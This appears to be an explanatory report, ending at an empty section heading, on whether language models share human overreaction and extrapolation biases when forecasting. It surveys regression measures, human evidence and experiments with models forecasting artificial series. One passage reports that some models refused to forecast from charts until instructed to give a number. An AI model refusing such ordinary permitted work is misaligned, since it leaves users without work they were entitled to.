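# Do language models inherit human extrapolation and overreaction biases in expectations?

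## Overreaction and extrapolation in human forecasts, and how they are measured

In economics, an expectation is a person's forecast of a future quantity, such as next year's inflation or the return on a share. Economists have gathered expectations in surveys and laboratories for decades, and they often find that people give recent news too much weight. For example, investors expect another good year after a good year on the stock market, and people who see an unusually high number in a random series guess too high for the next one. Large language models may have picked up the same error, because they learn from human text and their developers then tune them with human ratings. A growing number of experiments test whether they have.

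The answer matters because people already act on what these models tell them about money. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 Motley Fool survey in which two-thirds of respondents said they had used ChatGPT to help with investment decisions, and 35 percent used a language model for the final decision to buy or sell a stock. The survey covered people who already used generative AI, so the share among all investors is presumably lower. Models also produce forecasts inside other products. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) mentions lending, economic forecasting and automated trading. It also notes that the first automated investment advisers, which followed fixed portfolio rules, made retail investors less prone to chase trends, a gain that an adviser built on a trend-chasing model would undo.

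### Terms and a worked example

Researchers measure bias as a departure from the rational benchmark, which is the best forecast that the available information allows. Forecasters overreact when they revise a forecast more than the news justifies, and underreact when they revise it less. In both cases, as Bizzarri and d'Arienzo (2024) explain in *The social value of overreaction to information*, the forecast moves in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

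Extrapolation means forecasting that recent changes will continue. It is a bias only when the data do not warrant it. For example, someone who expects a town to keep growing after thirty years of steady growth is extrapolating, probably correctly.

An artificial series makes these definitions exact:

x(t) = ρ · x(t−1) + noise

In a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1), each value is a fraction ρ of the previous value plus a random shock that averages zero. The persistence, ρ, is the share of the current deviation from the mean (here zero) that one should expect to remain a period later. Suppose the latest value is 20. If ρ = 0.5, the best forecast of the next value is 10, and of the one after that 5. If ρ = 0, the best forecast is 0, because successive values are unrelated. If ρ = 1, the series is a random walk, and the best forecast is the no-change forecast, which repeats the last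 value of 20.

When ρ = 0.5, the latest value is 20 and the correct forecast is 10, a forecaster who answers 15 has overreacted by 5. That forecaster has not extrapolated the recent rise, because they still expect the series to fall. A forecaster who has just seen 10 and then 20, and who answers 25, has both overreacted and extrapolated. In finance the two errors usually occur together because a return is itself a change in price, so someone who expects high returns because recent returns were high expects recent price changes to continue.

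### Three measures

Researchers rely mainly on three regressions to detect these errors, in people and in language models alike.

| Measure | What the researcher regresses on what | Rational forecaster | Overreacting forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived persistence | Forecast on the latest value | Equal to the true ρ | Above the true ρ |
| Error-revision coefficient (b) | Forecast error on forecast revision | Zero | Negative |
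| Loading on past returns | Forecast return on past returns | Equal to the loading of realised returns | Above the loading of realised returns |

Perceived persistence is the easiest measure to interpret. If a person's forecasts rise by 0.8 on average whenever the latest value is higher by 1, that person treats the series as though ρ were 0.8, whatever its true value. For forecasts two periods ahead, the response should be compared with ρ², and so on for longer horizons. *Overreaction in Expectations* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2021) calls this measure implied persistence and also divides it by the true value, so a ratio of 2 means that the forecast responds twice as strongly as it should. The measure works only if the series is AR(1) and the forecaster has no information except its past values, which is rarely true outside a laboratory.

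The error-revision coefficient b was designed for the world outside, where nobody knows the true process or everything that a forecaster has read. It goes back to Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*. The researcher needs two successive forecasts of the same outcome. The revision is the new forecast minus the old one, the error is the outcome minus the new forecast, and the regression is

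error = a + b · revision + noise

A rational forecaster has b = 0. Forecasters know their own revisions, so if outcomes regularly fell short of the forecast after large upward revisions, a rational forecaster would notice and revise less.

The series above illustrates what determines the sign of b. Suppose ρ = 0.5 and the previous value was 0, so the forecaster initially expects 0 in every future period. When a value of 20 arrives, a rational forecaster raises the forecast for the next period from 0 to 10, and the average error is zero. A forecaster who raises it to 15 is 5 too high on average, an error of −5, or −1/3 of the revision. One who raises it only to 6 is 4 too low on average, an error of +4, or +2/3 of the revision. Over many such revisions, b is negative for the forecaster who revises too much and positive for the one who revises too little.

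Afrouzi and colleagues warn against reading too much into b, and their most serious concern is noise in the forecasts. Suppose ρ = 0 and a forecaster knows the right answer, zero, but reports it with a random slip every time. An upward slip raises the revision and lowers the error by the same amount. If the slips are uncorrelated and have equal variance, b is −0.5, even though the forecaster does not respond to the latest value. Perceived persistence is correctly 0.

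The size of b is also a poor measure of the size of the bias. When ρ = 0, the right revision is zero, so the entire revision is error. A forecaster who moves from 0 to 2 after seeing a value of 20 has b = −1, and so does one who moves from 0 to 18. For a nearly rational forecaster, b is also hard to estimate when persistence is low, because the forecasts barely change. When Afrouzi and colleagues simulated forecasters with a mild bias, the margin of error around b became very wide once persistence fell below 0.5.

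In stock markets, researchers usually measure extrapolation by regressing forecasts on the returns of recent weeks, months or years. The coefficient on each past return, called its loading, is the amount by which the forecast rises when that return is one unit higher. Whether a loading shows bias depends on how returns actually behave. A positive loading would be correct if high returns tended to follow high returns. But Chen and colleagues note that the returns of individual stocks tend to reverse over short horizons, so a rational forecaster would have negative loadings on recent returns, and a positive loading is a sign of bias.

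### Investors' expectations of the stock market

The best-known survey evidence on extrapolation comes from *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (Greenwood and Shleifer, 2014). Greenwood and Shleifer assembled six American sources from 1963 to 2011, including a Gallup poll of individual investors, a quarterly survey of chief financial officers and counts of bullish and bearish investment newsletters. Gallup asked people how optimistic they were about the stock market over the next twelve months, and Greenwood and Shleifer subtracted the share of pessimists from the share of optimists, whereas the financial officers gave a percentage return for the S&P 500.

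Expectations rose with past returns. In the Gallup series, when the market's return over the previous year was ten percentage points higher, net optimism was about nine points higher, and past returns alone accounted for 61 percent of the variation in optimism. The financial officers' forecasts were about 0.3 percentage points higher for the same difference in past returns. The relationship was positive in all six sources, though in one of them, a survey of individual investors begun by the economist Robert Shiller, it was too small to distinguish from zero.

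A positive loading does not prove an error, so Greenwood and Shleifer also compared expectations with later returns. Returns tended to be low after investors had expected them to be high. Converted to percentages, the return Gallup's respondents expected peaked at about 14 percent in January 2000, shortly before technology shares collapsed, and reached its low of 3.9 percent in February 2009, weeks before the market began to recover from the financial crisis.

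Some economists distrust surveys of investors' expectations because the answers might be noise, or because respondents who say they expect high returns might only mean that the news about companies is good. Greenwood and Shleifer reply that the questions are explicitly about the stock market, that the sources are correlated with one another (43 percent on average), and that more money flows into equity funds when investors report high expectations. This is a good answer to the charge of noise, but it is harder to be sure how large the investors' error was, because nobody observes the return that a rational investor would have expected, and the period contains only a handful of booms and crashes. Studies of individual stocks also find extrapolation, including one by Da, Huang and Jin on a contest in which people ranked stocks by expected return.

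### Professional forecasters, one by one and on average

Professional forecasters of inflation or output seem at first to make the opposite mistake. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a positive b for the consensus, the average across all forecasters in a survey, which means that the consensus underreacted. For American inflation roughly a year ahead, b was 1.2, so when the average forecast rose by one point, inflation later came in a further 1.2 points above the new forecast on average.

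*Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) ran the same regression on 22 series from two panels of American professionals, the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the Blue Chip survey, once using consensus revisions and once using individual forecasters' revisions. The consensus b was positive in 17 of the 22 series. The individual b was negative in 14, and significantly so at the 5 percent level in 8 of those. For nominal GDP growth, the consensus b was 0.56 and the individual b was −0.22.

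Individual forecasters can overreact while their average forecast underreacts, because they know different things. Suppose a quantity has a mean of 0 and a variance of 100, and each of many forecasters receives a private estimate of it with an independent error of variance 300. Three-quarters of the variance in each estimate is noise, so a rational forecaster would move only a quarter of the way towards it. If they all overreact by half, they move 0.375 of the way. When the true quantity is 10, the private errors cancel out across the group, so the average estimate is 10 and the average forecast is 3.75. Someone who saw all the estimates would forecast 10. The average forecast moves too little because no forecaster reacts to what the others know. In this example, b is −0.33 for individuals and +1.67 for the consensus.

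The overreaction of one half is close to what Bordalo and colleagues estimate using a formula known as diagnostic expectations. In one check for noise, they regressed the error at one horizon on the revision at another, so that a slip in a single answer could not enter both sides of the regression. The coefficient b remained negative, which is evidence against noise as the explanation as long as a forecaster's slips at the two horizons are unrelated.

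Overreaction was far from universal even among individuals. Their forecasts of unemployment and short-term interest rates moved too little, with b at 0.34 for unemployment and 0.20 for the federal funds rate, the overnight rate that the US central bank targets.

A coefficient estimated from a group's averaged forecasts can have the opposite sign to one estimated from the same group's individual forecasts. A language model's coefficient is therefore comparable only with a human coefficient computed in the same way.

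### Experiments with a known process

In surveys, researchers can't be sure what the forecasters knew or what the best forecast would have been. An experiment can control both. Afrouzi and colleagues recruited 207 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and randomly assigned each of them to an AR(1) series with ρ equal to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, with about 30 people for each value. The series had a mean of zero and shocks with a standard deviation of 20. Participants saw 40 past values, then in each of 40 rounds they forecast the next two values and saw the first of them appear. The instructions described the series only as a "stable random process". Forecasts closer to the outcome earned more points, and a rational participant could expect a bonus of about $5 on top of a fixed payment of $1.80.

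The results appear below. The last two columns translate persistence into forecasts after a value of 20, leaving aside the constant in the regression.

| True ρ | Perceived persistence | Best forecast after 20 | Forecast at perceived persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 9.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 4 | 12.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 8 | 15.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 12 | 17.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 16 | 18.2 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 20 | 19.8 |

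Perceived persistence rose with true persistence, so people did adjust to the series they saw, but too little. Their forecasts were about right on a random walk, and they overreacted more as the series became less persistent. At ρ = 0, where the series is pure noise, they forecast as though almost half of each deviation would last. Random errors cannot explain this result, because errors unrelated to the latest value do not change perceived persistence.

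The participants' errors also don't come from a lack of data or a poor understanding of such processes. When Afrouzi and colleagues fitted a standard statistical forecast to the same 40 values that participants had seen, its persistence was about equal to the true ρ. They also tested 204 MIT undergraduates in electrical engineering and computer science, and told half of them that the series was AR(1), giving them the formula but not the value of ρ. The errors of the two halves looked almost the same.

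In *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction*, Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo (2025) gave participants the formula for a series, including all its parameters, with persistence of either ρ = 0 or ρ = 0.6. Participants still overreacted, even at ρ = 0, where they had enough information to know that past values were useless for forecasting. Some participants also received private, noisy hints about the current value. Among the participants in this group who overreacted, Duffy and colleagues attribute 80 percent of cases at least partly to overestimating the series' persistence. The consensus forecast underreacted only when participants had different private hints, which supports the explanation that differences in information cause the gap between individual and average forecasts. It also suggests that averaging many answers from a language model to the same prompt should not create underreaction,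 since all the answers are based on the same information.

Overreaction also depends on how far ahead people forecast and what they have in view. The published version of the Mechanical Turk study, Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023), lists stronger overreaction at longer horizons among its three main findings. In follow-up tests in 2021, the researchers drew a red line at zero on the screen for some participants and required others to click on the value from ten periods earlier before each forecast. Both changes reduced overreaction. Afrouzi and colleagues conclude that people give the latest value so much weight because it is at the front of their minds, while using older values takes effort.

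People do not always overreact. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Afrouzi and colleagues found that stock analysts underreacted when forecasting sales for most companies, although b was still lower where sales growth was less persistent. A test of whether language models share the human bias therefore has to check whether their overreaction varies across settings as it does in people, because a model that overreacted by the same amount on every series would have a different bias.

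### How a language model is made

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The text for GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, came to about 570 gigabytes after filtering, according to Gao and colleagues. The resulting base model can continue a passage fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on prompts paired with good answers, then have people compare or rate its answers and adjust the parameters towards the kind people prefer. Many developers also train it on tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics problems. A prompt to the finished assistant changes its input but not its parameters. The pretraining text includes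 financial journalism, analysts' commentary and investors' forums, and the raters have expectations of their own, so human forecasting habits could enter at either stage.

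## How a model could acquire the bias, and what could be mistaken for it

Economists explaining why people overreact often start from representativeness, an idea the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1972. People who rely on it judge an outcome likely because it is typical of what they have just seen, and pay too little attention to how common it is. In a standard example, people overestimate how many Irish people have red hair. It comes to mind when they think of an Irish person because it is much more common among the Irish than elsewhere. About 10 percent of people of Irish descent have red hair, against less than 2 percent of people worldwide, according to *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025).

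Representativeness, described only in words, doesn't predict which way a forecast will err. *CogBias* (2026) lists the gambler's fallacy among its effects. People expect even a short run of coin tosses to look random, so after several heads they expect tails. A forecaster who thinks this way expects reversals, which is the opposite of extrapolation. Economists therefore need a formula to test representativeness in forecasts.

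### Diagnostic expectations

The usual formula, diagnostic expectations, comes from the economists Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer. Bizzarri and d'Arienzo explain how it follows from the red-hair example. For each trait, the formula divides the probability in the group by the probability in a reference group, raises this ratio to the power θ, and multiplies the true probability by the result. It then rescales the answers so that they sum to 1. If 10 percent of the Irish and 2 percent of all people have red hair, the ratio is 5. With θ = 0.5, the believed share of red-haired Irish people is about 21 percent, about twice the true share.

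In forecasting, the future value takes the place of hair colour, and the reference is a world in which the latest news merely confirmed the old forecast. If the forecaster's uncertainty follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both worlds, the distortion shifts the whole distribution without widening it, and the forecast becomes

diagnostic forecast = E(t) + θ · (E(t) − E(t−1))

Here E(t) is the rational forecast today and E(t−1) is the rational forecast of the same outcome made one period ago. A θ of 0 gives the rational forecast, and a θ of 0.5 means the forecaster revises 50% more than the news justifies. Negative values of θ give underreaction.

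Suppose that a series with a mean of zero rises from 0 to 20, and that θ = 0.5:

| Persistence | Rational forecast | Diagnostic forecast | No-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| ρ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

When ρ = 0, the new value carries no information about the next one, so the rational forecast does not change. The plain formula sets overreaction at half the rational revision, so it predicts no overreaction to pure noise. But the Mechanical Turk participants overreacted most when ρ = 0, with a perceived persistence of 0.45.

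### A rival account based on effort

Afrouzi and colleagues explain overreaction with a model in which older values take more effort to use than the latest one. Forecasters in the model are unsure of the long-run mean of the series and start by guessing that it equals the latest value. They can improve the guess by going through older values, but they stop before they have fully corrected it.

Suppose the true mean is 0, the latest value is 20, and the forecaster estimates the mean to be 9, which is 45 percent of the way to the latest value. If ρ = 0, the forecast is the estimated mean, 9. If ρ = 0.5, the forecast is halfway between 9 and 20, at 14.5, almost the same as the diagnostic forecast of 15. If ρ = 1, the mean is irrelevant and the forecast is 20. The two accounts are therefore hard to tell apart on a moderately persistent series but easy on noise.

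The next table compares both with the human participants' perceived persistence. The diagnostic column equals ρ + θρ(1 − ρ²), with θ = 0.34, which Afrouzi and colleagues estimated from the same people. The last column sets the estimated mean 45 percent of the way towards the latest value in every row. That figure was chosen to match people at ρ = 0, so only the other rows test it.

| True ρ | People | Diagnostic expectations | Misjudged mean |
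|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The full model of Afrouzi and colleagues fits better than this simplified column. When persistence is high, the mean matters less for the next value, so forecasters put less effort into estimating it, and their estimate of the mean stays closer to the latest value.

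The failure at ρ = 0 counts against the plain formula more than against representativeness. Bianchi, Ilut and Saijo (2025) developed a "smooth" version of diagnostic expectations, in which overreaction is stronger for weaker signals and longer horizons. The two accounts may also overlap, since Bizzarri and d'Arienzo mention costly information processing as one possible foundation for the diagnostic formula. Still, a language model could reproduce the human column exactly without judging by representativeness. It also would not need to share the human reason for neglecting older values, because it receives all of them in the prompt and processes every one.

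### Do language models judge by representativeness?

Researchers have tested this directly, mostly with problems that Kahneman and Tversky designed for people. In the best known, participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 percent of participants chose it. Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, found that ChatGPT consistently made the same mistake when it ran on GPT-3.5.

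Even in people, representativeness may not be the whole explanation. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) describes evidence that some people understand "and" or "probability" differently from the experimenters, and one experiment in which paying people for correct answers reduced the error rate from 58 to 33 percent. A language model may also have memorised the answer, because the problem is famous. *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, a review by Tang and Kejriwal (2024), describes tests in which GPT-3 got such classic problems roughly right but did much worse after minor changes to them.

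*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing in a much larger test of Jev, a specialised model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. Jev answered the original problem correctly all 500 times. On an adapted version with the same structure, it was wrong all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95 percent. Imperatrice and colleagues then wrote 30 more scenarios and collected 500 answers to each. Jev got 54 percent of these answers wrong, but its error rate varied widely between scenarios. It was always wrong in nine and always right in eleven.

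General-purpose models seem to do much better. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested five of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3, on 50 items of this kind and found errors in only 0 to 10 percent of cases. Current assistants therefore usually avoid the conjunction error, whether or not their forecasts are biased.

Problems about base rates (how common something is before one hears any details) are closer to forecasting because they require combining news with background knowledge. In *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Li and Rui (2024) told models about a group of 100 professors. In one version, 75 were computer scientists and 25 were in the humanities, and in the other these numbers were reversed. The models read a description of Jason, a professor chosen at random from the group, and gave the probability that he was a computer scientist.

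Without the description, the odds that Jason is a computer scientist are 3 to 1 in one version and 1 to 3 in the other. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, multiplies these odds by the strength of the description as evidence. That strength is the same in both versions, so the final odds should differ by a factor of 9. The test is unusually clean because this holds however strong the evidence is.

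When the description of Jason was uninformative, four of the six models gave odds that differed between the two versions by a factor very close to 9, the correct value. The factor fell to between 1.2 and 2.6 when he resembled a typical computer scientist, and to between 1.0 and 1.6 when he resembled a typical humanities scholar. For example, GPT-4o answered 78 percent in one version and 74 percent in the other, although 78 percent in the first implies about 28 percent in the second. In similar experiments, people's odds differed by a factor of about 2, where 5.4 was correct.

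Li and Rui also left out the base rates and described a student, Adam, who resembled a student of agricultural and veterinary science, the smallest of three fields. Five models gave a field a higher probability the more similar they rated Adam to its students, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.98, and a lower probability the more common the field was. When Li and Rui asked GPT-4o separately how common agricultural and veterinary science was, it gave 2 to 4 percent, but it used 10 to 30 percent when calculating the probability that Adam studied it.

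This is good evidence of representativeness, but the models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models can use a base rate when nothing distracts from it. In Cho and Koshiyama's tests, all 16 models repeated a stated base rate exactly, but the items contained no vivid description, so they don't show that newer models would pass Li and Rui's test.

Jeoung and colleagues studied stereotypes with a formula of the same form as diagnostic expectations. They asked six models where the Democratic and Republican parties stood on ten questions from an American election survey, and compared the answers with where the parties' supporters placed themselves:

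perceived Republican position = R + γ · (R − D)

R and D are the average positions of actual Republicans and Democrats, and γ corresponds to θ. γ averaged 0.44 for people who answered the same questions and ranged from 0.59 to 1.66 for the models. If Republicans averaged 4.5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats 3.5, people would place Republicans at about 4.9 and the models would place them between 5.1 and 6.2. However, γ varied greatly between questions, and on questions about morality the models' averages ranged from −0.33 to 0.90. Neither Jeoung and colleagues nor Li and Rui asked the models to forecast a series, so it is unknown whether the models that exaggerate stereotypes most also overreact most to recent data.

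### Two ways to inherit the bias from people

Gao and colleagues argue that language models learn the extrapolation bias from financial text in pretraining and that human ratings may reinforce it in post-training, but they don't test either claim.

The financial text in the pretraining data surely contains a lot of talk about trends, but it also contains research on reversals, textbook explanations of regression to the mean, and many warnings that past performance does not guarantee future results. Gao and colleagues don't estimate how much of each kind of text there is.

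The argument also assumes that a model trained to predict extrapolative text will extrapolate in its own answers. Pretraining teaches a model to continue any passage plausibly, so it learns to imitate both forum enthusiasts and sceptical economists. Whether its forecasts resemble those of the enthusiasts or the economists could depend on the prompt or on post-training.

Finally, habits learned from prose have to carry over to numbers. The prompts in these experiments often contain only a list of figures, with no company names or dates. Pretraining text also includes tables of real data, where a model does best by predicting the next figure correctly, whatever people expected it to be.

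If financial talk is the source, the bias should already appear in base models. It should also be stronger when a prompt labels a list of numbers as share returns than when it labels the same numbers as rainfall. The most direct test would be to train two small models, one on ordinary text and one on text without talk of financial trends, and compare their forecasts.

The argument that models acquire the bias from human ratings assumes that raters hold extrapolative beliefs and prefer answers that match them. Both are plausible, given how investors answer surveys. But raters seldom see numerical forecasts, which weakens the argument. Li and Rui describe tuning data with many classification, extraction and summarisation tasks, along with mathematics problems and their solutions. Ratings that favour optimism about a rising market in a few conversations about investing would also have to change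 how the model predicts the next number in an unlabelled series.

Li and Rui suggest a way in which training on ratings could create representativeness even if the raters had no such beliefs. Developers commonly train a separate reward model to score answers, using pairs in which a person preferred one answer to the other. The training minimises

loss = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)

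where σ is a function that turns the difference in scores into a probability. Li and Rui point out that this rewards attention to whatever distinguishes the two answers, and contains nothing about how common each kind of answer is. They conjecture that the language model learns from this to look for distinctive features and ignore base rates, while training on mathematics problems teaches it to apply Bayes' rule when a question looks like an exercise.

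The conjecture confuses two kinds of base rate. The loss does not account for how often each kind of answer occurs, but this does not mean the model will ignore how many professors are computer scientists. If raters preferred answers that used the number of computer scientists correctly, training with the same loss would teach the model to use it. Li and Rui did not compare models before and after this training, so their results can't show whether it caused the bias.

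To test either version, researchers would have to compare successive stages of the same model and see whether the bias grows when training on ratings begins. The effect may not be uniform, since post-training made some model families more optimistic and others less so in Cho and Koshiyama's comparisons. They also found that changing "a person" to "you" or "your friend" in a scenario moved estimates by less than two points in the two models they checked. A tendency to please the user is therefore unlikely to explain those models' optimism, though training could still have given them the raters' beliefs.

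### Explanations that need no inheritance

A model might overreact on an artificial series because it reasonably expects economic series to persist. Interest rates, unemployment and price levels all change slowly, and a short sample gives little evidence about whether a new series is different. Suppose a forecaster expects persistence to be about 0.8, give or take 0.3, and then sees 12 values of pure noise in which the measured persistence is 0. That measurement has a standard error of about 0.29, so the forecaster should give the data and the prior nearly equal weight and settle on about 0.38. If measured persistence is still 0 after 40 values, the best estimate falls to about 0.17. A researcher who compared these forecasts with the true persistence of 0 would record overreaction, even though the forecaster had used the evidence correctly.

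This explanation is less convincing for stocks. Gao and colleagues' stock prompts contain only 12 monthly returns, so a prior could strongly influence the forecast, but a well-informed forecaster would not expect an individual stock's returns to persist from month to month.

If a reasonable prior is responsible, overreaction should shrink as the model sees more data and disappear when the prompt gives the true ρ. The model should also underreact to series that are more persistent than it expects. Long-range forecasts provide another test. Suppose that a series has a mean of 0, ρ = 0.6 and a latest value of 20. A forecaster who wrongly believes that ρ is 0.85 will forecast about 4 for ten periods ahead, and the error will keep shrinking at longer horizons. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the mean is 9 will forecast about 9. Afrouzi and colleagues found that people's overreaction did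 not fade at long horizons, so they rejected mistaken persistence as its only cause.

A little evidence from outside finance suggests that models don't ignore new data in favor of their priors. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tracked the beliefs of reasoning models as they searched for the best experimental conditions, using their written reasoning and the experiments they chose. Prior information had helped the models little, either because they stuck to it and ignored the data or because they overreacted to the data and ignored the prior. The way their beliefs changed ruled out the first explanation. But a chemistry search is very different from a price forecast, and a prior belief in persistence can itself make forecasts more responsive to the latest value.

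The wording of the question could also produce the human pattern. In their artificial-series experiment, Gao and colleagues asked for the change from the latest value instead of the next value, to imitate how people start from the last point on a graph. After a value of 20 in a series with ρ = 0, the correct change is −20. A model that understates the change and answers −10 will appear to have a perceived persistence of 0.5. A model that always gave 55 percent of the correct change would reproduce the "misjudged mean" column above exactly, with the greatest overreaction on noise and none on a random walk. If the overreaction disappears when researchers ask the same model for the next value, understating changes was the cause.

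Another possibility is that language models give more weight to tokens near the end of the prompt, whatever those tokens represent. Some designs give less weight to tokens that are further away from the one being produced. In most forecasting prompts the latest value is also the one nearest the end, so this effect looks just like overweighting recent news. Researchers could distinguish the effect of position from that of recency by listing the values with dates, newest first. If the forecast then depends most on the oldest value, the cause is its position in the prompt.

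Models are sensitive to position in other tasks. When Imperatrice and colleagues asked Jev to choose between eliminating one risk and reducing total harm by more, it chose the larger reduction 99.6 percent of the time with that option last and 65.6 percent with it first. But in the 30 conjunction scenarios, Jev did better when the correct option came first, so it doesn't simply favour whatever it read most recently. Gao and colleagues greatly reduced overreaction by fine-tuning a model without changing its design, so architecture can't make overreaction unavoidable.

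The last alternative is poor arithmetic. To forecast an AR(1) series well, a model has to estimate a mean and a persistence from dozens of numbers, and a model that can't may just repeat the last value. In the weaker models that Li and Rui tested, wrong answers often came from faulty calculation or a misunderstood question. Poor arithmetic can't explain the professors problem, though, because changing "indicate" to "compute" made the stronger models apply Bayes' rule. In forecasting, researchers can check for poor arithmetic by giving the model a calculator or by asking it for the mean and persistence before the forecast. If it estimates both correctly and still forecasts too high after a high value, the problem is how it uses them. Researchers can rule out random slips by measuring perceived persistence instead of the error-revision coefficient.

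## Experiments with artificial series

When a computer generates a series, the researcher knows the best forecast exactly, and a language model cannot have seen the outcomes in training. Three groups of economists have tested language models this way. One found that large models forecast almost correctly one step ahead, while smaller ones overreacted. Another found signs of overreaction in a mid-sized model at every level of persistence. The third found that GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, responded about equally to the latest value whether or not it was informative. These results conflict less than they seem to because the groups used different measures, one of which turns negative even for an unbiased forecaster who makes random errors.

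### Six models shown charts

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, repeated the Mechanical Turk experiment with language models in place of people. They kept its six values of ρ, its mean of zero and its shocks with a standard deviation of 20, and generated 100 series for each ρ. They gave each model a chart of the first 40 values, which the prompt described as a "stable random process", and asked it to forecast the next two. They then gave it a chart with one more value and asked again, for five rounds in all. Each new prompt included the whole earlier conversation, so the model could compare its past forecasts with the actual values. This gave 500 one-step forecasts per model for each ρ.

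Six of the twelve models in the wider study could read charts. Bini and colleagues class three of them as large (OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro) and three as smaller versions from the same companies (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash). All six were released in 2023 and 2024 and are old by now. Models sometimes refused to forecast from a picture, so the researchers instructed them always to give a concrete number.

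For the large models, perceived persistence was close to the true ρ at all six values. For the smaller models, it was significantly too high, and the gap was widest when ρ was low, as it is in people. Random errors do not change perceived persistence, so this is good evidence that some language models overreact much as people do, while others do not, at least when forecasting one step ahead.

Poor chart reading does not explain the large models' good results. A model that could not make out the last point, and always answered near the middle of the chart, would look rational on pure noise. But it would underreact badly on a random walk, which the large models did not do.

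In a second experiment, Bini and colleagues asked for the next value and the value five periods ahead. The large models' five-step forecasts implied too much persistence, especially when ρ was low. This looks like a human bias that appears only at longer horizons, since people's long-range forecasts are also more biased than their short-range ones, but the measure of perceived persistence makes small errors at five steps look large. The correct slope of a five-step forecast on the latest value is ρ to the fifth power, so Bini and colleagues take the fifth root of the estimated slope. The next table, calculated for this report, shows the effect.

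| Slope of forecast on latest value | Rise in forecast after a value of 20 | Perceived persistence if one step ahead | Perceived persistence if five steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 0.33 | 6.6 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

Suppose the series is pure noise and a model raises its one-step and five-step forecasts by 0.6 after a value of 20. Its perceived persistence will appear to be 0.03 at one step, which is almost perfectly rational, but 0.5 at five steps. The large models may therefore have made the same small error at both horizons, as would happen if they placed the long-run mean slightly too close to the latest value. The direction of the five-step bias is clear, but its size may have been a fraction of a point on a series whose typical shock is 20.

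In the third experiment, the prompt also told the three large models that the series was a "fixed and stationary AR(1) process" and gave them the formula and the range of ρ, between 0 and 1, but not its value. One-step forecasts became more biased. Similar information had made no difference to the MIT students in the human experiment. Bini and colleagues suggest that too much information interferes with a model's answers, and found something similar when they gave models long instructions on questions about gambles.

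It is at least as plausible that a model looking at a chart can get the forecast roughly right by eye, but that a model given a formula may plug in a typical value of ρ, such as 0.8, without estimating it from the chart. The model would then overestimate persistence in noisy series and underestimate it in very persistent ones. The description was also wrong for the random walks, which aren't stationary. Supplying the actual value of ρ would have been more informative, because any remaining overreaction could not come from a reasonable belief that most series persist.

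### Qwen3-32B given numbers

Gao and colleagues tested one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. Because anyone can download it, they could later try to retrain it, but they first measured the untuned model. In each round, the prompt listed the latest 40 values as numbers and asked for the changes over the next two periods. Gao and colleagues computed the error-revision coefficient b from 1,248 pairs of errors and revisions for each ρ.

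The coefficient was negative and highly significant for all six values of ρ, and it weakened steadily from −0.456 at ρ = 0 to −0.260 at ρ = 1. Gao and colleagues conclude that Qwen overreacts and that, as in humans, the bias is strongest for the least persistent series.

Before accepting this, it helps to know what b would be for forecasters whose habits are known. The simplest is one who always repeats the latest value. For the outcome x(t+1), this forecaster's old forecast was x(t−1) and the new one is x(t), so

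revision = x(t) − x(t−1)

error = x(t+1) − x(t) = −(1 − ρ) · x(t) + noise

Let V be the variance of the series. The covariance of neighbouring values is ρV, so the covariance of x(t) with the revision is V − ρV, or (1 − ρ)V. The covariance of the error with the revision is therefore −(1 − ρ)²V. The variance of the revision is 2(1 − ρ)V. The coefficient b is the covariance divided by the variance:

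b = −(1 − ρ) / 2

A random walk has no fixed variance, but the formula still correctly gives zero, because the revision is the latest shock, the error is the next shock, and the two are unrelated.

### How random slips make b negative

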